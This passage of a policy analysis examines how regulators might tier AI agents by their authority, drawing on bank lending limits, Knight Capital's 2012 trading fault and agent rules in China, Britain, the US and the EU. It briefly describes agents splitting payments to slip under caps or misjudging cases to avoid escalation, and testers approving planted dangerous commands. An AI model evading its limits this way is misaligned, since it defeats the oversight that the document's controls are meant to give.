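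Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, simulated customers because there were no settled claims to use. When they set premiums by product alone, the average error was $17,700 per task. It fell to $569 when they added the customer's circumstances and a log of the agent's actions. A large improvement was to be expected, because they derived the simulated losses from much the same information. They conclude more generally that insurers can price an agent only in a defined role with bounded permissions, because an unrestricted agent has no comparable record. If that is right, compulsory insurance would in effect prohibit very open-ended grants of authority.

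An insurer that holds enough capital for each agent separately may still have too little overall. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so one fault could affect many customers at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that costs every customer €100,000 on average, compared with €1,000 in a normal year. By a formula from Xu and colleagues, the insurer's average loss per customer then has a standard deviation of almost €10,000, however many customers it has.

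Insurance can also make deployers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses proposals for mandatory cover and guarantee funds, and warns that insurance alone carries this risk unless liability depends on whether someone verified the agent's constraints. A reserve of the company's own money avoids the problem but ties up capital that a small company may not have. Boddy and Joseph suggest higher premiums for agents with more agency, but setting those premiums would face the same shortage of data.

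### What insurers asked in 2026

Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that by August 2026 insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies to account for autonomous agents. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a November warning from the insurance broker Lockton that agents' transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing.

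Insurers were already interested in permissions. According to the risk modelling firm CyberCube, as reported in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, they were watching whether agents have only the access they need, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions such as deleting data, and whether the company using them can detect abnormal behaviour. The broker Embroker's guide *AI Agent Identity Risk in 2026* tells businesses to expect questions about which systems an agent can enter and when a person must review its work.

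Trout and colleagues have the longest list of things to check. They would ask whether the agent recommends actions or executes them, how much oversight it has and how its access controls are set up. They would also check whether staff know the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three risky abilities: handling untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or making major internal changes. The invoice agent has all three because it reads suppliers' invoices, reads the company's ledger and sends payments.

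None of these lists includes how much money an agent may move. Trout and colleagues would measure exposure by usage, such as the number of calls to the model. The invoice agent would make few calls on a quiet night, and a busy memo agent might make more. Their questions distinguish an agent that trades for a brokerage from one that summarises documents for a law firm, but an insurer that used only those questions would have no figure to separate a €20,000 daily limit from a €20 million one.

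## What delegated limits in banking show

Banks have long set numerical limits on each employee's authority. A loan officer may be allowed to lend up to €250,000 without approval, and a broker's trading software may be allowed to send orders up to a preset total. These limits resemble the invoice agent's caps, so a regulator might hope to base tiers for agents on them. Whether that would work depends on why the limits work in banks and why they have sometimes failed.

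### How a bank delegates lending

*Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes how banks usually delegate lending authority. A bank's board typically approves the lending policy and reviews it every year. The policy states who may approve loans, change their terms or make exceptions. It generally sets a limit for each person or committee, either as a dollar amount or as a percentage of the bank's capital.

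An officer who decides alone is quick and clearly accountable, but exposes the bank to too much risk if the officer's ethics, knowledge or experience don't match the authority. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but it is slower, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for its decisions. At some banks, larger loans need approval from a higher level. A loan may also need it because the borrower has a poor history or risk rating, or because the loan breaks one of the bank's own rules. The OCC doesn't recommend any one arrangement, but notes that the board generally reviews any commercial loan big enough to damage the bank's finances if the borrower defaulted.

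International principles describe much the same system. The Basel Committee, through which bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, first published them 25 years ago and updated them in *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025). The current text, *General credit risk management* (2026), calls for an audit trail that identifies who contributed to each credit decision and who made it. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* cover how banks govern lending internally. According to a consultancy's summary, Management Solutions' *Publication alert*, the subjects include credit limits and decision-making, and a bank's management body should set thresholds for escalation.

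BNF Bank's *Management Committees* describes three levels of credit committee, each with a limit on what it may approve. Every committee includes staff from the commercial side and from credit analysis, and a credit analyst always chairs it. If the members disagree, the decision goes up a level, however small the loan.

### One loan on the ladder

Suppose an invented bank has this ladder:

| Total exposure to the borrower | Who can approve |
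|---|---|
| Up to €250,000 | One loan officer |
| Up to €1 million | The loan officer and a senior credit officer |
| Up to €10 million | The credit committee |
| Above €10 million | The board |

A bakery asks its bank for €200,000 to buy ovens. The loan officer could approve that amount without a colleague's sign-off, but the bakery already owes the bank €500,000 on its building and has an unused €150,000 overdraft. Its owner's café owes the bank another €300,000.

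| What the bank counts | Total | Level of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The new loan | €200,000 | One loan officer |
| Everything the bakery owes or could draw | €850,000 | Two signatures |
| The bakery and the café together | €1,150,000 | The credit committee |

The unused overdraft counts because the bakery could draw it tomorrow, and the café counts because the two businesses share an owner and might fail together. The Basel Committee wants banks to treat borrowers as one if they have common ownership or control, depend on each other financially, or have other strong links such as shared managers or family ties. Banks should also add up what a customer owes to different departments, since a customer may approach several.

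Those principles concern the most a bank will lend to a borrower. The OCC lists the size of the loan, not the borrower's total debt, among the factors that decide the level of approval. But if a bank applied its ladder to each loan separately, officers could easily avoid the limits. An officer with a limit of €250,000 could lend the bakery €1 million in four equal loans, each within the limit. If the limit applies to the total lent to the bakery, the second loan exceeds the officer's authority.

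Chen's insurance contract had the same problem with ten $50 coupons, and banks solve it the same way, by adding each new amount to a running total. Banks also partly answer the question of what that total should cover, by grouping together all borrowers who might fail to repay for the same reason.

The shared cause of an agent's losses may be a supplier, the agent itself or the model. Totalling payments by supplier would reveal that the invoice agent had paid the same fraudster nine times under three company names. A cap on the agent's total payments would limit the damage if it misread every invoice. A cap on the total for all the company's agents that use the same model would limit losses from a fault they shared. A bank can focus mainly on totals for each borrower because its loan officers rarely all make the same mistake at once.

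### What sets a person's limit

Under the Basel principles, a person's authority should match their expertise. The OCC instructs its examiners to consider whether a bank has defined its underwriters' authority to match their skills and the risks of the loans they handle. An officer with twenty years' experience of lending to farms might therefore have a high limit for loans secured on land and a much lower one for unsecured loans to start-ups. Collateral affects how much the bank would recover after a default, so two loans of €250,000 can put very different amounts at risk.

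An officer's record can also affect their lending limit. The Basel Committee wants internal reviews to give senior managers enough information to evaluate the people who approve loans. Some banks count the exceptions each officer makes to the lending policy. The OCC describes "postmortem" reviews that compare each problem loan with the bank's rules and with the borrower's finances at the time of approval. A bank that finds a pattern of bad decisions can reduce or withdraw the limit it gave the officer.

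A delegation can also expire. The EBA's draft guidelines limited how long delegated powers last and how many loans someone may approve under them. One reply to the EBA's consultation discussed reviewing and confirming the powers each year. Another, which the EBA published as *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, argued that the number of delegated decisions has no correlation with the risk a bank takes. That objection is reasonable for an officer who approves a few loans a week after reading each file, but it would be weak for software that can repeat a mistake thousands of times within hours.

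Banks can make exceptions to their limits. An officer who wants to lend outside the policy normally has to write down the reason and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. The OCC expects banks to add up the exceptions and report them to the board, because a set of loans can be risky even if every exception in it seemed justified. Too many exceptions suggest that the bank has drifted from its policy, but having none may mean that the policy is too loose for anything to count as an exception. Similarly, if the invoice agent went a year without asking for approval, its invoices might all have been routine, or its cap might be too high.

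The wording of a policy matters as much as its numeric limits. The OCC warns examiners about rules such as one that allows loans to businesses with a "reasonable" operating history, since each officer can decide what is reasonable. A rule that required a set number of profitable years would be much clearer. An agent told to pay "normal" invoices has similar latitude, and nobody could later prove that it had exceeded its authority.

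Banks also separate the people who lend from the people who control the limits, so an officer's limit doesn't depend only on the officer's willingness to respect it. Under the Basel principles, anyone who sends out funds or enters limits into the bank's computer should report to managers independent of those who find customers and approve loans. Examiners using the OCC's questionnaire check whether the bank has controls to prevent loans outside a person's authority, and other controls to detect any that are made anyway.

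### Loans that software approves

Many banks already let software approve car loans, credit cards and loans to small businesses. According to the OCC, the software can approve or decline an application, or recommend either result. Recommendations generally go to a member of staff for a decision. Most applications for unsecured loans never reach staff, because banks save money by automating as many decisions as they can.

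A program that makes lending decisions is a closer precedent for agents than a loan officer is, because the bank has delegated authority to something nobody can promote or dismiss. The bank controls the program through the criteria for each result. Managers with the appropriate authority approve those criteria, and the bank keeps an audit trail of the decisions.

Credit-scoring programs are still a limited precedent for AI agents. A credit-scoring program receives an application and returns one of four answers, so a bank can test it on thousands of old applications and know every kind of action it can take. The invoice agent reads documents that strangers wrote, decides what to do about them and operates a payment service. Two of the program's four answers also pass the case to a person automatically, whereas an agent may have to detect unusual cases itself. The OCC wants banks to apply sound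 model-risk management to credit-scoring programs, but US model-risk guidance excludes AI agents.

### Limits before a trade

Trading software needs different controls because it can act faster than anyone can review a file. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. The rule covers trades that customers direct, trades the broker makes for them and trades with the broker's own money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against a large broker, sets out the rule's main requirements.

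A broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, measured in total for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, their total over a short period is too large, or they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

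The rule therefore combines a cumulative limit with limits on individual orders and on bursts of orders, much as the invoice agent has a cap for each invoice and another for each day. It also requires the controls to work before an order enters the market, so reporting a breach the next morning would not satisfy it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in SMARS, the program that sent its orders to exchanges. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares at the time. SMARS split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to wherever shares were available.

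Knight had updated SMARS so its customers could use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a colleague to check. When orders for the new service reached that server, the setting started Power Peg instead.

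Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The old code therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. It turned 212 small retail orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes.

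Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74. The average trade was only about 100 shares. The fault was in the number of orders, so a cap on the size of each one would have let nearly all of them through.

Knight had a gross position limit of $2 million on the "33 Account", the internal account where the unexplained trades collected. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion gross, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control, so SMARS could keep trading however large the position grew. Knight also had no firm-wide threshold that would have blocked further orders.

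Having that threshold would have mattered more than its exact level. A firm of Knight's size would have needed a limit much higher than $2 million to do its normal business. With a limit of $500 million, the software would have stopped after about three and a half minutes. If the loss had been proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million.

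Knight relied on people to watch its positions. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool only showed trades that had already happened. It raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. Knight also had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

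The maximum-loss formula for the invoice agent uses a single number, k, for the time it takes someone to notice a mistake and stop the agent. At Knight, staff noticed the problem very quickly but took most of the 45 minutes to stop it. To get a realistic value for k, a company should therefore rehearse switching the agent off as well as test how soon its staff spot a mistake.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that fault without asking whether it had adequate controls against other kinds of erroneous orders.

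An inspector who had read only Knight's account limits would have recorded a $2 million limit for the 33 Account, but the software could build up positions worth billions. This gap between granted and effective authority arose entirely because the limit in the policy was not linked to the program that sent the orders.

### When the limit measures the wrong thing

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that counted the shares they held but ignored orders still waiting in the market. A trader with a $10 million limit and a $9 million position could have another $5 million of orders outstanding without exceeding the limit. If all of them were filled, the position would reach $14 million. An agent's daily cap has the same weakness if it counts payments only once they appear on a bank statement. The invoice agent could send many more than ten payments before the first one was counted.

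The best-known case involving a human trader is Jérôme Kerviel's at the French bank Société Générale. By January 2008 he had built up bets of about €50 billion on European share prices. He hid them by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which made his net exposure look small. The bank limited his net exposure but had no comparable limit on the gross size of his positions. Closing the positions cost the bank €4.9 billion.

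A gross limit would have been harder to evade, since fictitious trades would have added to the total instead of offsetting real ones. But the measure was only part of the problem, because Kerviel could also make entries in the records the bank used to calculate his exposure. An agent that keeps a company's ledger and pays its invoices could be in the same position, even without any intent to deceive. If it records a payment under the wrong date or as cancelled, a daily cap calculated from the ledger will let the agent spend more. The daily total should come from the bank or the payment software, whose records the agent can't edit.

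A limit on net positions would also have missed most of Knight's error, even though no one was trying to hide anything. Knight's net position was $350 million, about a nineteenth of its gross position.

### What carries over to agents

Limits on amounts carry over to AI agents almost unchanged. A program can check a payment against a cap more reliably than a loan officer can remember the cap. But an agent with authority to pay €250,000 can put more money at risk than an officer with authority to lend it. Most borrowers repay, and the bank may have collateral if they don't, whereas a company that pays a fraudster may recover nothing.

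Aggregation also applies to agents and is more necessary for them. A loan officer who wanted to split a large loan into many small ones would have to prepare a file for each and hope that no colleague noticed the pattern. An agent can split a payment without effort and may do so for an innocent reason, for example to finish its task when the payment service rejects anything above €2,000. Knight's program had no motive, yet it split its trading into orders too small to attract attention individually.

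Banks' escalation rules only partly transfer to AI agents. Software can send every payment above €2,000 to the finance manager, but it can't as easily identify the smaller payments that also need review. Banks identify smaller loans that need escalation from the borrower's history, the risk rating and any exceptions to policy. If the invoice agent makes that judgement itself, it can avoid escalation by misjudging the case. The company could have separate software check for new suppliers, changed account numbers and invoices without purchase orders.

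The person at the next level must also be able to refuse. A bank's credit committee receives a written analysis and decides on a modest number of loans. In many banks, an independent credit officer whose main goal is loan quality takes part. Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making*, which quotes the EBA's guidelines, describes policies and controls for handling conflicts of interest among people who make credit decisions. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were approving steps in their own task, and they let through most of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. A finance manager who wants the invoices paid before a holiday is in a position closer to the testers' than to the committee's.

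Authority should be easier to revoke from software than from a person. A bank that withdraws an officer's authority has to tell the officer and everyone who might act on the officer's signature, while a company can cancel an agent's credentials in seconds. But someone has to know which credentials to cancel, and the cancellation must also apply to queued payments and any sub-agents. Knight's staff could have stopped SMARS at any point in the 45 minutes, but they had no rule requiring them to do so before they understood the fault.

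### What doesn't carry over

A bank employee, unlike an agent, can lose a bonus or a job, and may go to prison for lying about exceeding a limit, as Kerviel did. The threat evidently doesn't deter everyone, which is one reason banks have other controls. The Basel Committee also warns that a bank can encourage people to exceed their limits if it pays them for the short-term profits they make by doing so. Still, a bank can set somewhat looser limits for people who have a reason to hold back than a company should set for an agent.

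The market access rule deals with the problem by making a person responsible for the software's limits. The chief executive must personally certify the controls, which gives someone senior a reason to ask how they work. This did little good at Knight, whose chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and the reviews behind the certificate had not considered whether SMARS might malfunction. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's limits work, and a test in which the agent tries to exceed them would be much stronger evidence.

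Lending is also slow. A commercial loan passes through analysis, approval, legal documents and payment, often with different people at each stage, and any of them may notice a mistake. Even a reckless officer can make only so many loans before the next internal review. SMARS made almost 1,500 trades a second. At that speed, a control that depends on someone reading a report is useless, and only limits that software applies before the action work. The invoice agent, which makes ten payments a night, falls in between. Daily reconciliation would be a meaningful control on it, but not on an agent that trades shares.

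The last difference is how long a good record stays relevant. A bank raises an officer's limit after years of good decisions because the same person will make the next one. An agent's record is less durable because its developer can replace the model overnight and its deployer can change its instructions or tools. Power Peg presumably worked well enough before 2003, but that record was no longer evidence that it worked after 2005, when Knight moved one function and didn't test the remaining code.

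Agents are easier than loan officers to test before they start work. A bank cannot ask a new officer to decide ten thousand old applications first, but a company could have an agent process ten thousand old invoices in a test environment, compare the results with what it actually paid, and repeat the test after every change of model. This would supply some of the evidence that a career provides, though not about frauds that nobody had tried when the old invoices arrived. A company could reasonably start a new version on a low cap and raise it as evidence accumulates, as a bank does with a new officer, provided that it lowers the cap again when the version changes.

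### Internal limits and legal limits

A bank's lending limits are mostly internal controls, and supervisors check that they work. OCC examiners reviewing a loan ask whether the person who approved it had enough authority under the bank's own limits. They also consider the bank's size, complexity and risk, so an approval limit that is sensible at a large bank might be reckless at a small one. An officer with a limit of €1 million is in the same legal class as a colleague with a limit of €100,000, and neither has to register or pass an audit because of their limit.

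The market access rule is closer to what a regulator of agents might want, because it requires limits and specifies what they must do, but it leaves each broker to choose an appropriate threshold. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight violated the rule because its controls couldn't stop the orders, it had described and reviewed those controls badly, and its certificate was defective. It also broke separate rules on short selling. The SEC didn't have to decide what dollar threshold would have been appropriate.

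Banking law does set some fixed limits. Under the OCC's *Lending Limits* (2023), for example, a bank's total loans to one corporate group generally may not exceed 50% of the bank's capital and surplus. That limit applies to the bank as a whole, not to an officer, and the bank can't simply accept heavier duties in return for lending more, as a company could by moving its agent into a higher tier.

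Its use of a percentage also adjusts the limit to the size of the company. A loss of €100,000 might bankrupt the company in the running example but would hardly be visible in the accounts of a large bank. A percentage of capital is therefore a better measure than a fixed amount if a tier is meant to protect deployers from their own agents, but a bad one if it is meant to protect other people, because a supplier or a patient suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company that caused it. A percentage would also let the richest companies give their agents the most authority before any extra duties applied.

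Banks' limits also cover little besides money, so regulators can't use them to grade the hospital agent that reads medical records or a coding agent that can delete a database. For those agents, the useful precedents in banking are separation of duties, audit trails and second signatures, but none of these provides a number for setting tiers.

Above all, the limits work within a system of supervision that most deployers of agents don't have. A bank's examiners can demand its policies, test a sample of its loans and require changes if staff have lent beyond their authority. The company in the running example has no such examiner, so it could raise the invoice agent's cap from €2,000 to €200,000 without anyone outside the company knowing.

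## How current rules for agents treat authority

Several governments now have rules or guidance that cover agents. Most of these governments want deployers to control an agent's authority, but they assign duties based on something else, such as the field the agent works in. If they used authority instead, raising the invoice agent's cap from €2,000 to €200,000 could give the company new duties the same day.

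### Who decides in China

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, main economic planning body and industry ministry jointly issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. The Opinions promote agents as much as they restrict them. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the Opinions identify 19 typical uses in fields from scientific research to social governance.

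Point 6 of the Opinions concerns who makes a decision. It calls for clear boundaries between:

- decisions that only the user may take
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take alone

Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to make the final decision on them. The agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

This comes close to describing granted authority. The company could reserve the approval of new suppliers for its staff, require authorisation for payments above €2,000, and leave smaller payments to the invoice agent. But point 6 doesn't specify which actions belong in which group, so a company that let its agent pay €2 million alone would also have drawn a clear boundary. The user's final say also gives little protection against fraud unless the user can exercise it before the money leaves.

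Point 11 bases its tiers on "application scenarios and potential impacts", not on the division in point 6. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator decide which uses are permissible, and can require filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, rules set by platforms, and industry self-regulation.

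The memo agent clearly does office work. The invoice agent is harder to classify because paying suppliers is office work in most companies but also moves money. If a regulator treated it as office work, it would be in the same tier as the memo agent. A regulator could also read "potential impacts" as including the amount an agent may spend, which could lead to a different result. The Opinions don't provide a way to measure this.

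The choice of trigger is a little surprising, because the internet regulator attributes the risks to agents' authority. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributes privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to characteristics such as agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions.

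Using an agent's field still has practical advantages, because a health regulator already knows hospitals and an agent's field changes less often than its settings. But a filing can quickly go out of date. Huxiu's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the example of an agent that can only read email in the morning, installs an add-on for sending it in the afternoon, and has access to a payment service a week later, all under the same product name. The article therefore argues for checks at three levels: the product, the agent with its current permissions, and the individual action.

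Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider some catastrophic scenarios overstated, because people can still limit an AI's authority through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdowns. That confidence is reasonable when software enforces the limits, but at Knight Capital nobody had connected the account's limit to the program that sent the orders.

### Whether the Opinions are enforceable

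Based on the official text, the Opinions appear to be instructions to government agencies and industry that companies can't be fined for breaking. Xinhua calls them "implementation guidelines" and mentions neither a start date nor penalties. The provisions on security and governance set no dates or fines either. They mostly direct agencies to study, explore or improve something. Point 5 calls for faster research into policies and regulations for AI agents, which suggests the authorities don't regard the Opinions as those regulations.

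The same is true of the tiers. Under Point 11, regulators impose filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so a company's duty to file would have to come from one of those. Therefore 8 May 2026, when the authorities issued the policy, is not a deadline for complying with it.

The Opinions may still lead to binding rules. For example, they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and those standards could specify permissions in much more detail than point 6 does.

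### Framework 3.0 and a rule from Shanghai

China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Huxiu, it lists the risks of agents separately and covers each stage of an agent's life, including design, instructions, planning, tool use, memory and shutdown. This could help a deployer find weak points, such as credentials that would still work after the invoice agent was retired. But a list of risks by stage doesn't rank agents by authority, so it doesn't supply the measure that point 11 lacks.

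A trial rule in Shanghai directly limits the authority of agents that help supervise government purchasing, however capable the model is. Huxiu reports that the rule defines these agents as auxiliary tools. They may not replace the body with the legal power to make a finding or decision, and people must be able to review their work. An inspector could check fairly easily whether an agent's finding takes effect without an official's decision, but it would be harder to tell whether the official had read the finding before agreeing to it.

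The Opinions also propose platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. In September the organisation that runs China's domain-name registry launched a platform that verifies agents' identities. As Huxiu points out, knowing which agent is asking doesn't establish why it should be allowed to make a payment. A declaration of capabilities wouldn't either, because both agents in the running example could truthfully declare that they can compose a payment order.

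### British licences depend on the activity

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms' conduct. On 24 November 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, its guidance for companies that develop or deploy agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may require FCA authorisation, in effect a licence: payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

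A product can also come to need a licence after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains other functions. If a budgeting app gained permission to move its users' money, that change in authority might mean its provider needed a licence, even though the model was the same.

The licensing test still depends on the service provided rather than the agent's authority. The provider of a chatbot with no tools may need a licence if the chatbot gives people personal financial advice. The company probably wouldn't need a licence for its invoice agent, which can pay out €20,000 a day, because paying its own bills isn't a financial service to anyone else. Raising the agent's cap wouldn't change that. A software firm that sold bill-paying agents to other companies would have more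 reason to ask the FCA whether it needs a licence.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, comes closer to recommending authority as a measure. Sheldon Mills writes that how much an agent matters to regulators depends on its permissions, how far it makes its own decisions and which steps need a person's approval. He expects financial firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or important to a customer. These would be the firms' own tiers, however, and Mills considers the law's activity-based test broadly sound.

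He worries mainly that the test may miss influence, since a general-purpose chatbot could shape many people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, he recommended that the FCA monitor how advanced models affect the test and ask the government to strengthen two sets of powers that can reach otherwise unregulated companies. A trigger based on authority would also miss this influence, because the chatbot would need permission only to answer questions.

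### What licensed firms have to find out

Under the FCA's guidance, licensed firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in normal operation and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. Albu reports no scale or threshold for autonomy, so a firm with a highly autonomous agent has more to explain but isn't in a different legal class.

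Firms also have to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what it might be liable for if it does. The company's bank could ask for proof of the invoice agent's limits, or refuse its payments.

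The FCA suggests that consumers either approve each transaction or let an agent operate within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter. In *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers. India's payment network offers account holders a similar choice but also fixes the amounts.

The FCA may develop the idea further. In October 2026 its chief data officer, Rusu, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution of actions. Mills had recommended something similar in July. He wants an agent to act under a limited mandate that the user authorises in advance and can withdraw.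 He also found that existing payment rules assume a person approves each payment.

Such a framework could let a bank check an agent's authority without relying on the customer's word, but it wouldn't necessarily set heavier duties for agents with more authority.

### How much autonomy British firms allow

The FCA and the central bank have also asked firms what their agents do. Their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), had 196 respondents, of which 105 answered the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results:

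| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row, and 2% of 105 firms is only about two firms. The rows are also hard to tell apart. The invoice agent has payment caps, so it acts within predefined rules, but nobody is involved while it works overnight, so it could belong in the second row or the last. The table doesn't show how much money any of these agents can move.

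In response to a survey question about tasks, no more than 9% of financial firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, even within the next year. A tier for agents that can make payments without approval would therefore cover few financial firms at first. The survey didn't cover companies outside finance that use agents to pay their bills, and there could be far more of those.

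The answers on governance suggest that many firms would struggle to show the understanding that the FCA now expects. Although 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### Agents are outside American model-risk guidance

American bank supervisors advise banks on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank should instead use its general risk management to decide which controls an agent needs.

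Oddly, the exclusion means that the guidance covers a statistical program that scores loan applications but not an agent that reads the same applications and approves loans. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank ran the invoice agent, neither the agent nor the program that enforced its daily cap would count as a model.

Including agents in the guidance would have had a limited effect, because it isn't enforceable and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies also expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

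Its method would suit agents fairly well, though. The agencies recognise that similar models can pose different risks at different banks, so they ask each bank to judge how material a model is. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to keep track of it and monitor its performance, while a material model warrants more rigorous oversight.

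For a payment agent, the obvious measure of exposure would be its spending limit, so an agent with a daily cap of €20 million would be more material than one with a cap of €20,000. Exposure isn't quite the same as authority, because a model that only advises on a large portfolio has high exposure but no permission to trade. But the method shows that bank supervisors are willing to let an amount of money influence how much oversight a system gets.

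The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, promised a request for information "in the near future" that would cover banks' use of agentic AI. Such a request invites comments from banks and the public but doesn't create duties, so the agencies would have to issue something further to bring agents into the guidance.

Other American rules can still limit what an agent does. For example, the market access rule would apply to a broker's AI agent, as it did to Knight's much simpler program.

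### European uses and exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies to agents through its general definition of an AI system, which covers software that operates "with varying levels of autonomy". An agent's high-risk status depends mainly on whether the Act lists its intended use. The Act's compute threshold applies separately to the model's developer, regardless of how much authority a deployer grants the agent.

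An agent's permissions have little effect on whether it counts as high-risk under this list. If the company asked its memo agent to rank job applicants and write a memo about the best ones, the agent would become a high-risk system without gaining any permissions. The company's invoice agent would still not be high-risk with a daily cap of €20 million, because paying suppliers isn't a listed use.

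Authority does matter under an exception in Article 6. A system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exception covers, for example, narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. An agent that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but one that rejects applicants would not. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would remain high-risk even if a recruiter made every decision.

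The exception doesn't distinguish an agent that ranks applicants from one that rejects them on its own. The Act addresses that difference through a duty in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The agent that rejects applicants on its own would therefore need stronger oversight, although both agents would be in the same class. The duties for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how regulators will judge proportionality.

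European data protection law is closer to a trigger based on access. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process only the personal data each purpose needs, and to make it accessible only as far as that purpose requires. For an agent, this amounts to a duty to grant narrow permissions. The GDPR also requires a formal assessment before an organisation processes health data on a large scale. A hospital would probably need one for an agent that could read every patient's record, even if the agent couldn't change anything. This is a useful precedent because it covers read access, which financial measures miss. But the requirement depends on the planned processing, so a broad permission that nobody intended the agent to use might not trigger an assessment.

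### Advice in Singapore

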